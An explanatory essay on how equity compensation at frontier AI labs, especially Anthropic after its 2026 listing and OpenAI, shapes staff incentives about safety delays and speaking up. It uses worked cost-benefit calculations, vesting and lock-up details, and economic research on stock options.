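# Financial incentives of AI lab staff and the public interest

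## How AI lab staff are paid and where the public's interest may differ

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They pay researchers and engineers a salary plus equity, meaning shares in the company or rights whose value follows the share price. The equity vests, which means employees earn it in steps over years of service and lose the unvested part if they leave early. Technology companies have paid people this way for decades, though rarely on this scale. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price, its employees' options and share awards came to about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The company had about 5,300 staff.

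Critics of equity pay argue that it gives thousands of staff a financial reason to build advanced AI faster than is good for the public. Employees whose savings depend on their company's share price gain when the company grows fast and beats its rivals. Delaying a model for more testing could lower that price, as could telling the board that the model is dangerous, and employees who resign in protest give up their unvested shares. Most of the harm from a model released too soon would fall on people who own no shares in the company. As a result, the critics say, staff are less likely to restrain the companies than they might otherwise have been. Any step of this argument could be wrong. Staff may care about other things more than money, or have no say over the release date. An accident may lower the share price more than a delay would. The public may also want faster development because it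 uses the products.

People inside the labs share some of the worry. In August 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared people were joining for the wrong reasons, so interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if the company one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, recounts that one candidate admitted on an anonymous workplace forum to answering that this would not be a happy outcome. In late November, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a company divided between people hoping to profit from the listing and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

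Two pay packages with the same face value can give employees quite different reasons to act, so a reader can't tell from the headline figure alone whether the critics are right about a given lab. It helps to know what the company has granted, what must happen before the employee gets it, when the employee can sell it, and what would destroy its value.

### What the company grants

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee one share once they have met a condition, normally a period of service. It is worth the same as a share. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. Using the option gains the employee S − K when the share price S is above the exercise price K, and the employee has no reason to use it when S is below K.

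EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's final prospectus lists staff stock options over 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. The options' average exercise price is $2.91, so far below the offer price of $83 that they behave almost exactly like shares. At the offer price, the average option carries a gain of $80.09 before tax. If the share price halved, the option holder would lose 52% of that gain, while a restricted stock unit would lose 50% of its value.

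The holder of an option with an exercise price of $83 would profit from every dollar the share price rose above $83, but would lose nothing more however far it fell below. This encourages risk-taking in a way that owning a share does not. Anyone judging whether a lab's options encourage risk therefore needs to know the exercise price, not just the total share count.

OpenAI developed under the control of a nonprofit, and until its restructuring in October 2025 it gave staff profit participation units rather than ordinary stock. These were contractual claims on a portion of the future profits of its for-profit arm, up to a cap. OpenAI was losing money, so the units paid out no profits. Their value depended on what investors would pay for them, and investors priced them much as they would have priced shares in a fast-growing company. Staff now hold ordinary stock, which is quite different legally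 but gives them much the same incentive.

Staff incentives also depend on the employer's other businesses. Google DeepMind and Meta pay staff in shares of groups that earn most of their money from advertising, so a delayed model affects the share price less than it would at a company that sells only AI. The critics' argument therefore applies most strongly to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares depend almost entirely on AI for their value.

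### What must happen before it pays

American start-ups usually vest equity over four years with a one-year cliff, which is the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for Carta, a company that manages share registers for start-ups, explains that the first 25% vests all at once at the end of that year. One venture investor put the top of the range for research scientists' grants at a late-stage start-up at $4 million. An employee with a grant of that size would get nothing if they left after eleven months and $1 million if they left after twelve. With no cliff and monthly vesting, the same grant would release about $83,000 a month from the start.

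*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must stay before any equity vests, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove the cliff. xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer. OpenAI's stated reason was that new employees should feel free to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. The same freedom applies to a new hire who objects to something in the fifth month, who previously risked losing all their equity. The rest of the grant still takes years to vest, so an employee who objects can still lose that part.

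Walker's explanation is more commercial. A lab bidding against the richest companies in the world loses more by failing to hire a good researcher than by having one leave after six months with a considerable sum. OpenAI's equity was also far easier to turn into cash than a normal start-up's, so getting it early was worth more to the recipient.

A retention award is extra money or equity given only to people who stay for a set period. OpenAI made a large round of them in August 2025, just before it released GPT-5. The Verge reported that about 1,000 researchers and engineers would receive awards ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, paid quarterly over two years. An award like this makes leaving expensive again for people whose original grants have mostly vested.

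On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, all of its outstanding restricted stock units were still subject to a service condition. At $83 a share, they were worth about $85 billion, an average of $16 million per employee, though Anthropic certainly has not distributed them evenly.

In all these awards, the company pays staff for time served, and the value of that pay depends on the share price. None of the terms described here adds money for shipping a model by a certain date or reaching a benchmark score, so "performance" in this kind of pay mostly means the performance of the shares. Individual contracts can include terms that a prospectus doesn't, so someone reviewing a lab's pay from the inside should look for bonuses linked to launches, revenue or capability targets, particularly among research leads and sales staff. Such bonuses would reward speed directly, whereas equity rewards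 it only to the extent that investors do.

### When staff can sell

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff can hold valuable stock for years without having the cash to buy a house. The labs have addressed this with tender offers, organised sales in which employees may sell some of their shares to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic held one in 2026, before its listing. After selling, employees have less of their wealth tied to the company's success.

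A listing creates a market but does not open it to everyone at once. Under a lock-up, insiders may not sell for a period after the shares start trading, or may sell only in stages. Very little insider stock went into Anthropic's offering itself: Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares, of which existing holders supplied fewer than 24 million. The stages that follow, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets them out from the prospectus, run like this:

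| Date | Shares newly free to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers who are not founders |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1.7 billion |

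More stock is released after each earnings report over the next year, and the later rows cover outside investors as well as staff. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. More than half is left for later in 2027. During those months, the typical Anthropic employee is wealthier than ever and has almost all of that wealth in a single stock.

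The stock opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and finished the second at $88.30. Between those two closing prices, staff options and awards lost about $25 billion in value, or an average of about $4.7 million per employee. Staff could sell only their first 10% during this time.

Anthropic has also considered restricting how staff sell their shares. Reuters, citing a report by The Information from before the listing, described discussions about requiring every employee to use a preset trading plan, known in the US as a 10b5-1 plan after the securities rule that allows it. The holder fixes the timing, amount and price of sales in advance. Companies normally require this only of top executives and some finance and legal staff. Reuters did not report a final decision. The purpose is to prevent insider trading, and a preset plan rightly stops an employee who learns of an alarming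 test result from selling before the news gets out. But it also means that the employee's own savings depend on how the news is received and whether it comes out at all.

### What would destroy its value

Employees who leave early lose their unvested equity. Anything else that can ruin an award does so through the share price, and Anthropic's already reflects a great deal of optimism. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's Saïd Business School, who said the company now had to grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". EconoTimes reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and had committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure. A slow year could make those commitments hard to meet, so employees who have read these figures can see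 that delay would be expensive, even if they have no launch bonus.

Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes mostly about AI risk, concluded from Anthropic's registration statement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of its business plan is AI that helps build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its competitors without it. He also found the company unwilling to slow down alone, whatever it might accept for the industry as a whole. In the final prospectus, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic disclosed that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month, and warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and hurt its revenue growth. Companies list every conceivable danger in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning proves little about how managers behave. But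 Anthropic has now acknowledged on record that safety work can cost shareholders money, and the delay shows that it has sometimes accepted that cost.

Accidents can also destroy value, which the critics tend to overlook. A model that helped cause a disaster could bring lawsuits, bans and the loss of customers, and the share price would probably fall. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to be careful as well as a reason to hurry. But the incentive to be careful is limited because a share cannot fall below zero. With about 13.4 billion shares outstanding at $88.30, Anthropic's shareholders as a group could lose at most around $1.2 trillion, and other people would bear any damage beyond that. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it.

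### How much the labs pay, and the bidding of 2025

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Fore adds that this pay equaled about 46% of OpenAI's revenue. Stock pay at Google, the nearest precedent among large technology start-ups, averaged about $250,000 per employee in today's money around the time it went public. Salaries for many OpenAI jobs started at a little over $200,000.

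OpenAI's $1.5 million and Anthropic's $43.9 million measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the cost of one year's stock pay. Anthropic's, which EconoTimes gets by dividing the employee pool by the headcount, adds up awards from several years and values them all at the listing-day price, after an enormous rise. It also doesn't deduct tax or the about $5.2 billion that staff must pay to exercise their options.

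The Anthropic average doesn't describe a typical employee either. Cameron cites estimates by the data site Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million; CNBC put the second group at 400 or more. If Hill.com is about right, nearly half the staff had less than $10 million, under a quarter of the average. These figures come from outsiders' models, because the prospectus gives totals but no distribution. Someone who joined in 2022 may have a stake a hundred times as large as that of a teammate who joined in the summer of 2026 and reviews the same test results. Salary still matters to the newer employee, and Anthropic was advertising base pay of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers in November 2026.

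Much of the increase came from competition for researchers in 2025. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta's employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people had seen offers of about that size, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. Both men had an interest in how the offers were described. OpenAI granted its retention awards within two months and ended its vesting cliff within six. Walker found that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose by more than 30% in the year to December 2025, while the average package for a new start-up hire was half what it had been in 2022.

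Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that competition for staff was "exceptionally intense" and had escalated. In December, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei was asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they had done so, in the hope that the rivals would tire of hearing it. This competition complicates any redesign of a lab's pay, because a lab that granted less equity, or made people wait longer for it, would be doing so while competitors tried to recruit its staff.

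### What owners, staff and the public stand to gain or lose

Owners and managers both want the company to be worth more, and at Anthropic the two groups overlap at the top. Each of the seven co-founders held about $19.9 billion of stock at the offer price, and *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes their stakes as nearly equal. Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, most of it in stock, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). That pay hardly matters as an incentive compared with his stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder with causes to fund still has a reason to want a high share price.

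Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its directors' legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight to give each. This duty doesn't change employees' own financial incentives, and neither do the special voting shares and the trust that Anthropic has set up to choose most of its board, because a restricted stock unit is worth the same whoever elects the directors.

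Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an exception. He took a salary of $76,001 in 2024 and owned no equity in the company as of February 2026. OpenAI has still moved quickly, and a direct shareholding cannot explain why Altman hurries. This is a reason to be careful about attributing a lab's pace to pay alone, since ambition, fear of rivals and sincere belief in the product could all produce the same pace.

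Staff mostly share the owners' interests, but their wealth depends more than an ordinary investor's on how their company fares against its rivals. A pension fund that holds Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft does fairly well whichever of them leads, while an employee with nearly everything in one stock needs that company to win. Employees are also members of the public. They and their families would live through an AI disaster like everyone else, and many joined a lab because they took that possibility seriously. Their financial stake adds to these motives without replacing them.

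The public's interest is harder to state because AI can both help and harm the public. If a new model speeds up drug research or makes legal advice affordable, delaying its release withholds those benefits. The risks are accidents, deliberate misuse, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His own fortune roughly doubled ten months later. People also differ in what they have to lose. A patient waiting for a treatment would want a model released sooner than a translator losing clients would.

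A lab can have an incentive to stop testing a model earlier than the public would want. Suppose a model is ready, and each further week of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure by r. Let V be what the public loses from a week's delay, and H the total harm if the failure happens. Another week is worth it for the public when rH is greater than V. The lab compares smaller quantities: v, the value it loses itself from a week's delay, and h, the part of the harm that it would bear. It wants another week when rh is greater than v. The lab will therefore stop testing too early, for some values of r, whenever its share of the loss from delay (v/V) is greater than its share of the harm from failure (h/H).

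Suppose a week's delay costs the public $1 billion and the lab $0.5 billion. A catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, but the lab's owners can lose at most the company's value, $1.2 trillion. If a week of testing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points, it reduces the public's expected loss by $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion cost of the delay, so the public should want the test. The owners' expected loss falls by only $0.36 billion, which is less than the $0.5 billion the delay costs the lab, so the test is against the lab's financial interest.

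A smaller failure, such as an embarrassing fault, might cost $10 billion in refunds and lost contracts, all borne by the lab. The lab will then keep testing as long as each week cuts the risk by more than 5 percentage points, while the public would prefer to have the product unless each week cuts it by more than 10. The same company can therefore test too much for faults that hurt its customers' confidence and too little for disasters that would hurt everybody. Staff who hold its shares have the same incentives.

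Competition raises v but not V. When a lab delays, some of its customers go to a competitor whose model does nearly the same job. The lab loses all the income from those customers, but they lose little by switching, so one lab's delay often hurts its shareholders much more than the public. A delay by every lab at once partly reverses this, because no lab loses customers to another and the public has to go without the new models.

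Nobody knows V and H, and much of the disagreement about AI is about them. Opinion polls at least show which way people lean. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed US adults in the spring of 2025. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses human abilities. 64% thought that nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, and 5% backed fast development with little regulation.

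The institute advocates a position on this issue, but Gallup found the same preference by a similar margin. Both surveys covered only Americans and predate the breakthroughs and incidents of 2026. The questions were also about slower development in general, and someone who favors it might answer differently if told that a particular medicine would arrive a year later. The majorities are large enough to suggest that most Americans would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but the surveys don't show how much.

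## Calculating what a delay or a warning costs an employee

A delay may lower the price of an employee's shares in a frontier lab, and a catastrophe could kill the employee along with everyone else. A short calculation puts both losses in dollars. Its figures are illustrative, and anyone judging a particular lab should replace them with better ones.

Let W be the value of the employee's equity and d the share of that value that a delay destroys, so the delay costs the employee dW. Let v now stand for the employee's value of a statistical life, which is the amount they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Someone with a v of $12 million would pay $12,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts v at around $10 million for a 40-year-old American. Lab staff are richer than average, so their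 v is probably higher.

If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by r, the extra safety is worth rv to the employee. The delay costs them dW, so they benefit overall when r is greater than dW/v. With W at $6 million, d at 5% and v at $12 million, the delay costs them $300,000, and they benefit overall if it cuts the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Whether 2.5 points is a lot depends on how dangerous the employee thinks AI is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). At 25%, the delay would have to remove a tenth of the risk. At 10%, it would have to remove a quarter, which is a lot for a few weeks' work. An employee who puts the risk at 1% would lose by any such delay, however well the company used the time, because a delay cannot remove more risk than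 there is. Two colleagues with identical pay can therefore disagree about a delay because their estimates of the risk differ.

### The same calculation for the public

Suppose the delay costs the world $100 billion, and value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. That is less than the employee's $12 million because most people are much poorer and could not pay as much for safety. The delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000. (The earlier example about testing supposed a catastrophe that did $5 trillion of damage. Here everybody dies, so a much smaller reduction in risk is enough.)

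The employee's threshold is 2,000 times the public's. Spread over the whole population, the delay costs $12.50 a head, while the employee loses $300,000.

This leaves out people who would die because medical advances came later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and that AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. About 7 million people die in six weeks. If AI would have saved them all, a six-week delay has to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth it, about seventy times the earlier figure. If AI would have saved one in ten, the threshold is about 0.01 percentage points. Both figures overstate the harm from a delay at one lab, since its competitors would keep working.

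Bostrom calculates that if people now have 40 years left on average and successful AI would give them 1,400, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. He still finds that waiting is often worthwhile when researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In many of his models, the best choice is a pause of months or a few years, preferably just after a lab has built the system it plans to release, because researchers can then test that system directly.

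These results count only people alive today. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent". Counting later generations changes the answer a good deal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a parent who could delay dangerous science by a year, and the harm doubles if the parent cares about a grandchild as well as a child. Someone who cared equally about every future generation would accept hardly any risk of extinction for faster growth.

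Bostrom also notes that waiting is most dangerous for the old and the sick. Healthy people in their early twenties die at a rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year, so a six-week delay lowers their chance of survival by less than 0.01 percentage points, even if AI would have protected them from every cause of death. Compared with a cancer patient, a young engineer at a lab has much less medical reason to hurry and much more financial reason.

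### What it costs to speak up

An employee who supports a delay that managers are already considering loses money only through the fall in the share price. One who objects when the company wants to go ahead may lose their job and their unvested equity, and will probably not change the decision.

Let U be what the employee loses by objecting and q the chance that the objection changes the decision. Speaking up is worthwhile for the employee only if the delay would cut the risk by more than U/(qv). With U at $3 million, q at 1% and v at $12 million, that threshold is 25. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so a purely selfish employee would stay quiet even if the delay would turn certain death into certain survival. The formula slightly overstates the case for speaking up because it ignores the fall in the share price if the objection succeeds.

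Employees who object do not always lose everything, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing the $3 million would mean an average loss of $300,000. The required reduction would then be 2.5, which is still impossible.

Much smaller penalties are enough to deter people too. After subtracting the $300,000 that a successful objection costs in share value, the most that a selfish employee should give up is q(rv − dW):

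| Fall in risk if the delay happens | 1% chance of changing the decision | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $3,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 percentage points | $9,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 |
| 25 percentage points | $27,000 | $270,000 | $1.35 million |

An employee who cares only about themselves, believes a delay would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and has a 1% chance of causing that delay should risk no more than $9,000. That is less than two weeks' pay at the bottom of the range Anthropic was advertising for senior software engineers. A missed bonus or a lawyer's bill could easily cost more. Letting objectors keep their equity would therefore not be enough to make speaking up worthwhile for such an employee.

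The result changes if the employee cares even slightly about other people. Suppose a delay would cut the risk by only 0.1 points and the employee again has a 1% chance of bringing it about. Objecting then lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which saves 80,000 lives on average in a population of 8 billion. The $3 million comes to $37.50 per life, and most people would say they would pay that to save a stranger.

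In practice, few people's generosity multiplies so neatly, and an employee can't be confident that a delay would help by 0.1 points or at all. They may also hope that a colleague will object instead, since they would be just as safe and keep their shares. But the gap between the two results is so large that concern for others must be nearly all of the reason to object. Given these numbers, Amodei's worry about people joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons makes sense, because a lab staffed by people who care mainly about money would get very few warnings.

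### How much a delay lowers the share price

The 5% figure is a guess, and in its first public test at Anthropic, the share price rose instead of falling. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. An employee with $6 million of stock would have gained $420,000 that morning.

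The delay may not have caused the rise. Amodei's post also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, and rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares were also volatile. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that their sharp fall on the second day of trading came amid a wider sell-off in AI stocks. One morning of trading is too little to measure a 5% effect in such a volatile stock, but it is some evidence against assuming that investors always punish a short delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Investors might react quite differently to a delay that followed an alarming test result.

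If every lab slowed down together, d might be close to zero. With d at 0.2%, the delay would cost the employee $12,000 and would be worth it if it reduced risk by 0.1 points. Staff who oppose a delay at their own lab can therefore reasonably support a law that delays everyone. Similarly, Amodei wants all labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A general slowdown would probably still lower share prices somewhat, because the growth investors are paying for would arrive later.

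Selling shares lowers W. An employee who sold all but $1 million of the original $6 million would lose only $50,000 from a 5% fall, and the threshold would drop from 2.5 points to about 0.4. But employees can't sell unvested shares, so selling does much less to reduce what they would forfeit by objecting. After a tender offer, staff may well worry less about delays but be just as nervous about speaking up.

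### When extra money matters less

An extra $300,000 matters less to someone who is already rich, but they would still lose everything if they died. Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model of AI risk around this idea. The model is about society as a whole, but the same reasoning shows why v should rise with an employee's wealth.

In the first version, society can run advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society should stop when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years' consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. An American's year of life is now worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises determines when society should stop.

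Economists describe this with a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise welfare. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years under log utility, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start the AI in either case. Jones admits that the annual risks are made up.

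The second version has a single risk of extinction, which society takes at the moment it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even infinite wealth does not justify much risk. Longer lives do, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

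Jones concludes that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people. Applying the same curves to an employee who spends $200,000 a year, five times the average, gives a v of about $61 million with log utility and about $270 million if γ is 2. The threshold for supporting the delay then falls from 2.5 points to 0.5 or 0.1. This extrapolates far beyond the average American, and an employee whose fortune is mostly in shares they cannot yet sell may not live like a rich person. Still, it suggests that $12 million is too low for many lab staff, so the basic calculation overstates how willing they should be to hurry. But even with v at $270 million, speaking up at a cost of $3 million for a 1% chance of success would be worthwhile only if success cut the risk by 110 percentage points, which is impossible.

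Hopes of a longer life could lead rich staff to favor speed again. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. The middle column of Jones's results suggests one reason. A person who expects AI to double their lifespan has a lot to gain from living to see it, and that gain doesn't shrink as they get richer.

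### Money held before AGI arrives

Some staff may value money more than these calculations assume because they think they will soon lose the chance to earn it. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If AGI does nearly all paid work, wages may collapse, leaving people to live on what they already own.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over work that people used to do, and each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when that AI is invented. Households therefore compete to be rich before then, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. The model shows what people would do if they expected this, but it doesn't show that lab staff expect it.

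The evidence that they do is anecdotal. The writer Jasmine Sun has talked to many lab researchers off the record. Introducing an interview with her for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Qureshi lists fear of a "permanent underclass" among the researchers' motives, alongside genuine optimism and the belief that nobody can stop the technology. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in an essay carried by CuencaHighLife that people expect few chances to make money in the future, and that "many people are just cogs in the machine". In *The Permanent Grind Class*, the newsletter's writer asked friends in Silicon Valley how much money it would take to escape the underclass. The minimum was about $10 million, and one friend wanted $50 million to get his parents and siblings out too. Some had at first joked about it and were now working harder than ever.

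If an employee thinks that a dollar held before AGI will be worth five ordinary dollars, the $300,000 loss feels like $1.5 million, and the threshold for supporting a delay rises from 2.5 points to 12.5. A fixed wealth target can distort the choice even more. Someone with $10.2 million who believes they need $10 million to be safe would drop below that amount after a 5% fall, and might resist a delay that would matter little to a colleague with $30 million.

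The belief can also give staff a reason to want delay. Someone trying to get rich before AGI has more time if AGI comes later, so they should welcome an industry-wide slowdown as long as their own lab doesn't fall behind. Newer staff with small stakes have the most to gain from extra years of saving. But if AGI makes everything cheap and governments share out the proceeds, money saved beforehand will matter less than it does now. A reviewer can better judge how strong this motive is at a given lab by asking staff what they expect than by looking at their pay.

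### What shareholders cannot lose

The basic calculation leaves out the equity an employee would lose in a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. People who take dangerous jobs expect their families to inherit what they own, but nobody would inherit anything if everyone died. Adding the $5.7 million of equity that would remain after the delay to the $12 million for the employee's life lowers the threshold from 2.5 points to about 1.7. This calculation still counts only the employee's own life and shares, and leaves out the other 8 billion people.

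If a disaster leaves a functioning economy behind, owners' losses are capped by limited liability, the rule that shareholders don't have to pay the company's unpaid debts themselves. Suppose an employee holds $6 million of stock in a lab worth $1.2 trillion, and the lab has to pay for all the damage it does. A $100 billion accident would cost the employee $500,000. Any accident costing $1.2 trillion or more would wipe out the full $6 million, so the employee has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds $1.2 trillion.

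Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether the leading labs could survive a bill for $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. The technology giants clearly could, but many start-ups plausibly could not, though Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have managed by raising more money. Anthropic's value has since grown about twentyfold, so a $20 billion bill would now hurt the company but not bankrupt it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry.

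Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected limited liability to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. The race for market share seemed to Trout at least as important. Removing the cap on liability would also do nothing about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It would matter most for disasters that cause more damage than a company is worth but leave the courts working.

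Shareholders bear some of the cost of other companies' accidents. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that a serious incident at any frontier lab could hurt its business. Staff therefore have a reason to want competitors to be careful too, though caution at their own lab can't protect them from a competitor's mistake. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. An employee estimating how much harm a release might do to the public would need other sources.

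## Does equity make staff work faster, or only stay longer?

An employee with $6 million of Anthropic stock would lose $300,000 if a delay cut the share price by 5%. The stock gives the employee a good reason to dislike delays but little reason to work harder, because one person's daily work barely moves the price. At the $88.30 close, $6 million is about five millionths of the company, so an employee who adds $1 million to its value gains about $5. Chang (2001), writing for Stanford's business school, describes an ambitious new graduate at a multibillion-dollar company who might earn less than a dollar in options by creating $1 million for shareholders.

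Equity gives each employee little financial reason to work harder, even at frontier labs, which have so few employees for their value that each person matters more than at an ordinary large company. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees all contribute equally to its value, one who works 10% harder, or about four extra hours a week, raises that value by 0.0019%, which adds $113 to a $6 million stake. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because employees gain from everyone else's work whether or not they make an effort themselves.

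### Why companies grant equity anyway

In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) used a survey of companies that gave options to most of their staff to test whether incentives could explain the grants. They assumed each company had chosen the size of its grants sensibly, then calculated how much extra work the options would have to produce.

At one company with more than 10,000 employees, a middle manager earned $90,000 a year and received options, worth $272,000, to buy about a millionth of the company. Most people dislike having so much money in one risky asset, and Oyer and Schaefer put the cost of that risk to the manager at $22,600 a year. The grant would make sense as an incentive only if it led the manager to produce an extra $63,500 a year, through effort the manager minded no more than losing about two cents. If such valuable work took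 so little effort, the company could surely get it for less money, for instance by having a boss judge the manager's performance. Oyer and Schaefer rejected the incentive explanation and concluded that companies probably grant options to keep staff and to attract people who are optimistic about the company.

*Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (Oyer, 2002) explains how options help to keep staff. When an industry booms, rivals offer its workers more money, and share prices usually rise too. A promise of $100,000 in cash for staying may then be too small, but options that were worth $100,000 have become more valuable. In a slump the options lose value, so the company doesn't have to cut salaries, and few employees leave, because outside offers have fallen too. AI labs fit this theory closely, since the enthusiasm that raises their share prices also raises what competitors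 will pay for their researchers.

Options also attract optimists. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the shares to rise by 25% a year would prefer the actual mix of salary and options to an equally expensive cash salary at 205 of 216 companies. At three of the four companies they studied in detail, an employee with average risk tolerance who expected 10% growth would have preferred cash. Restricted stock units require less optimism because they keep some value when the price falls.

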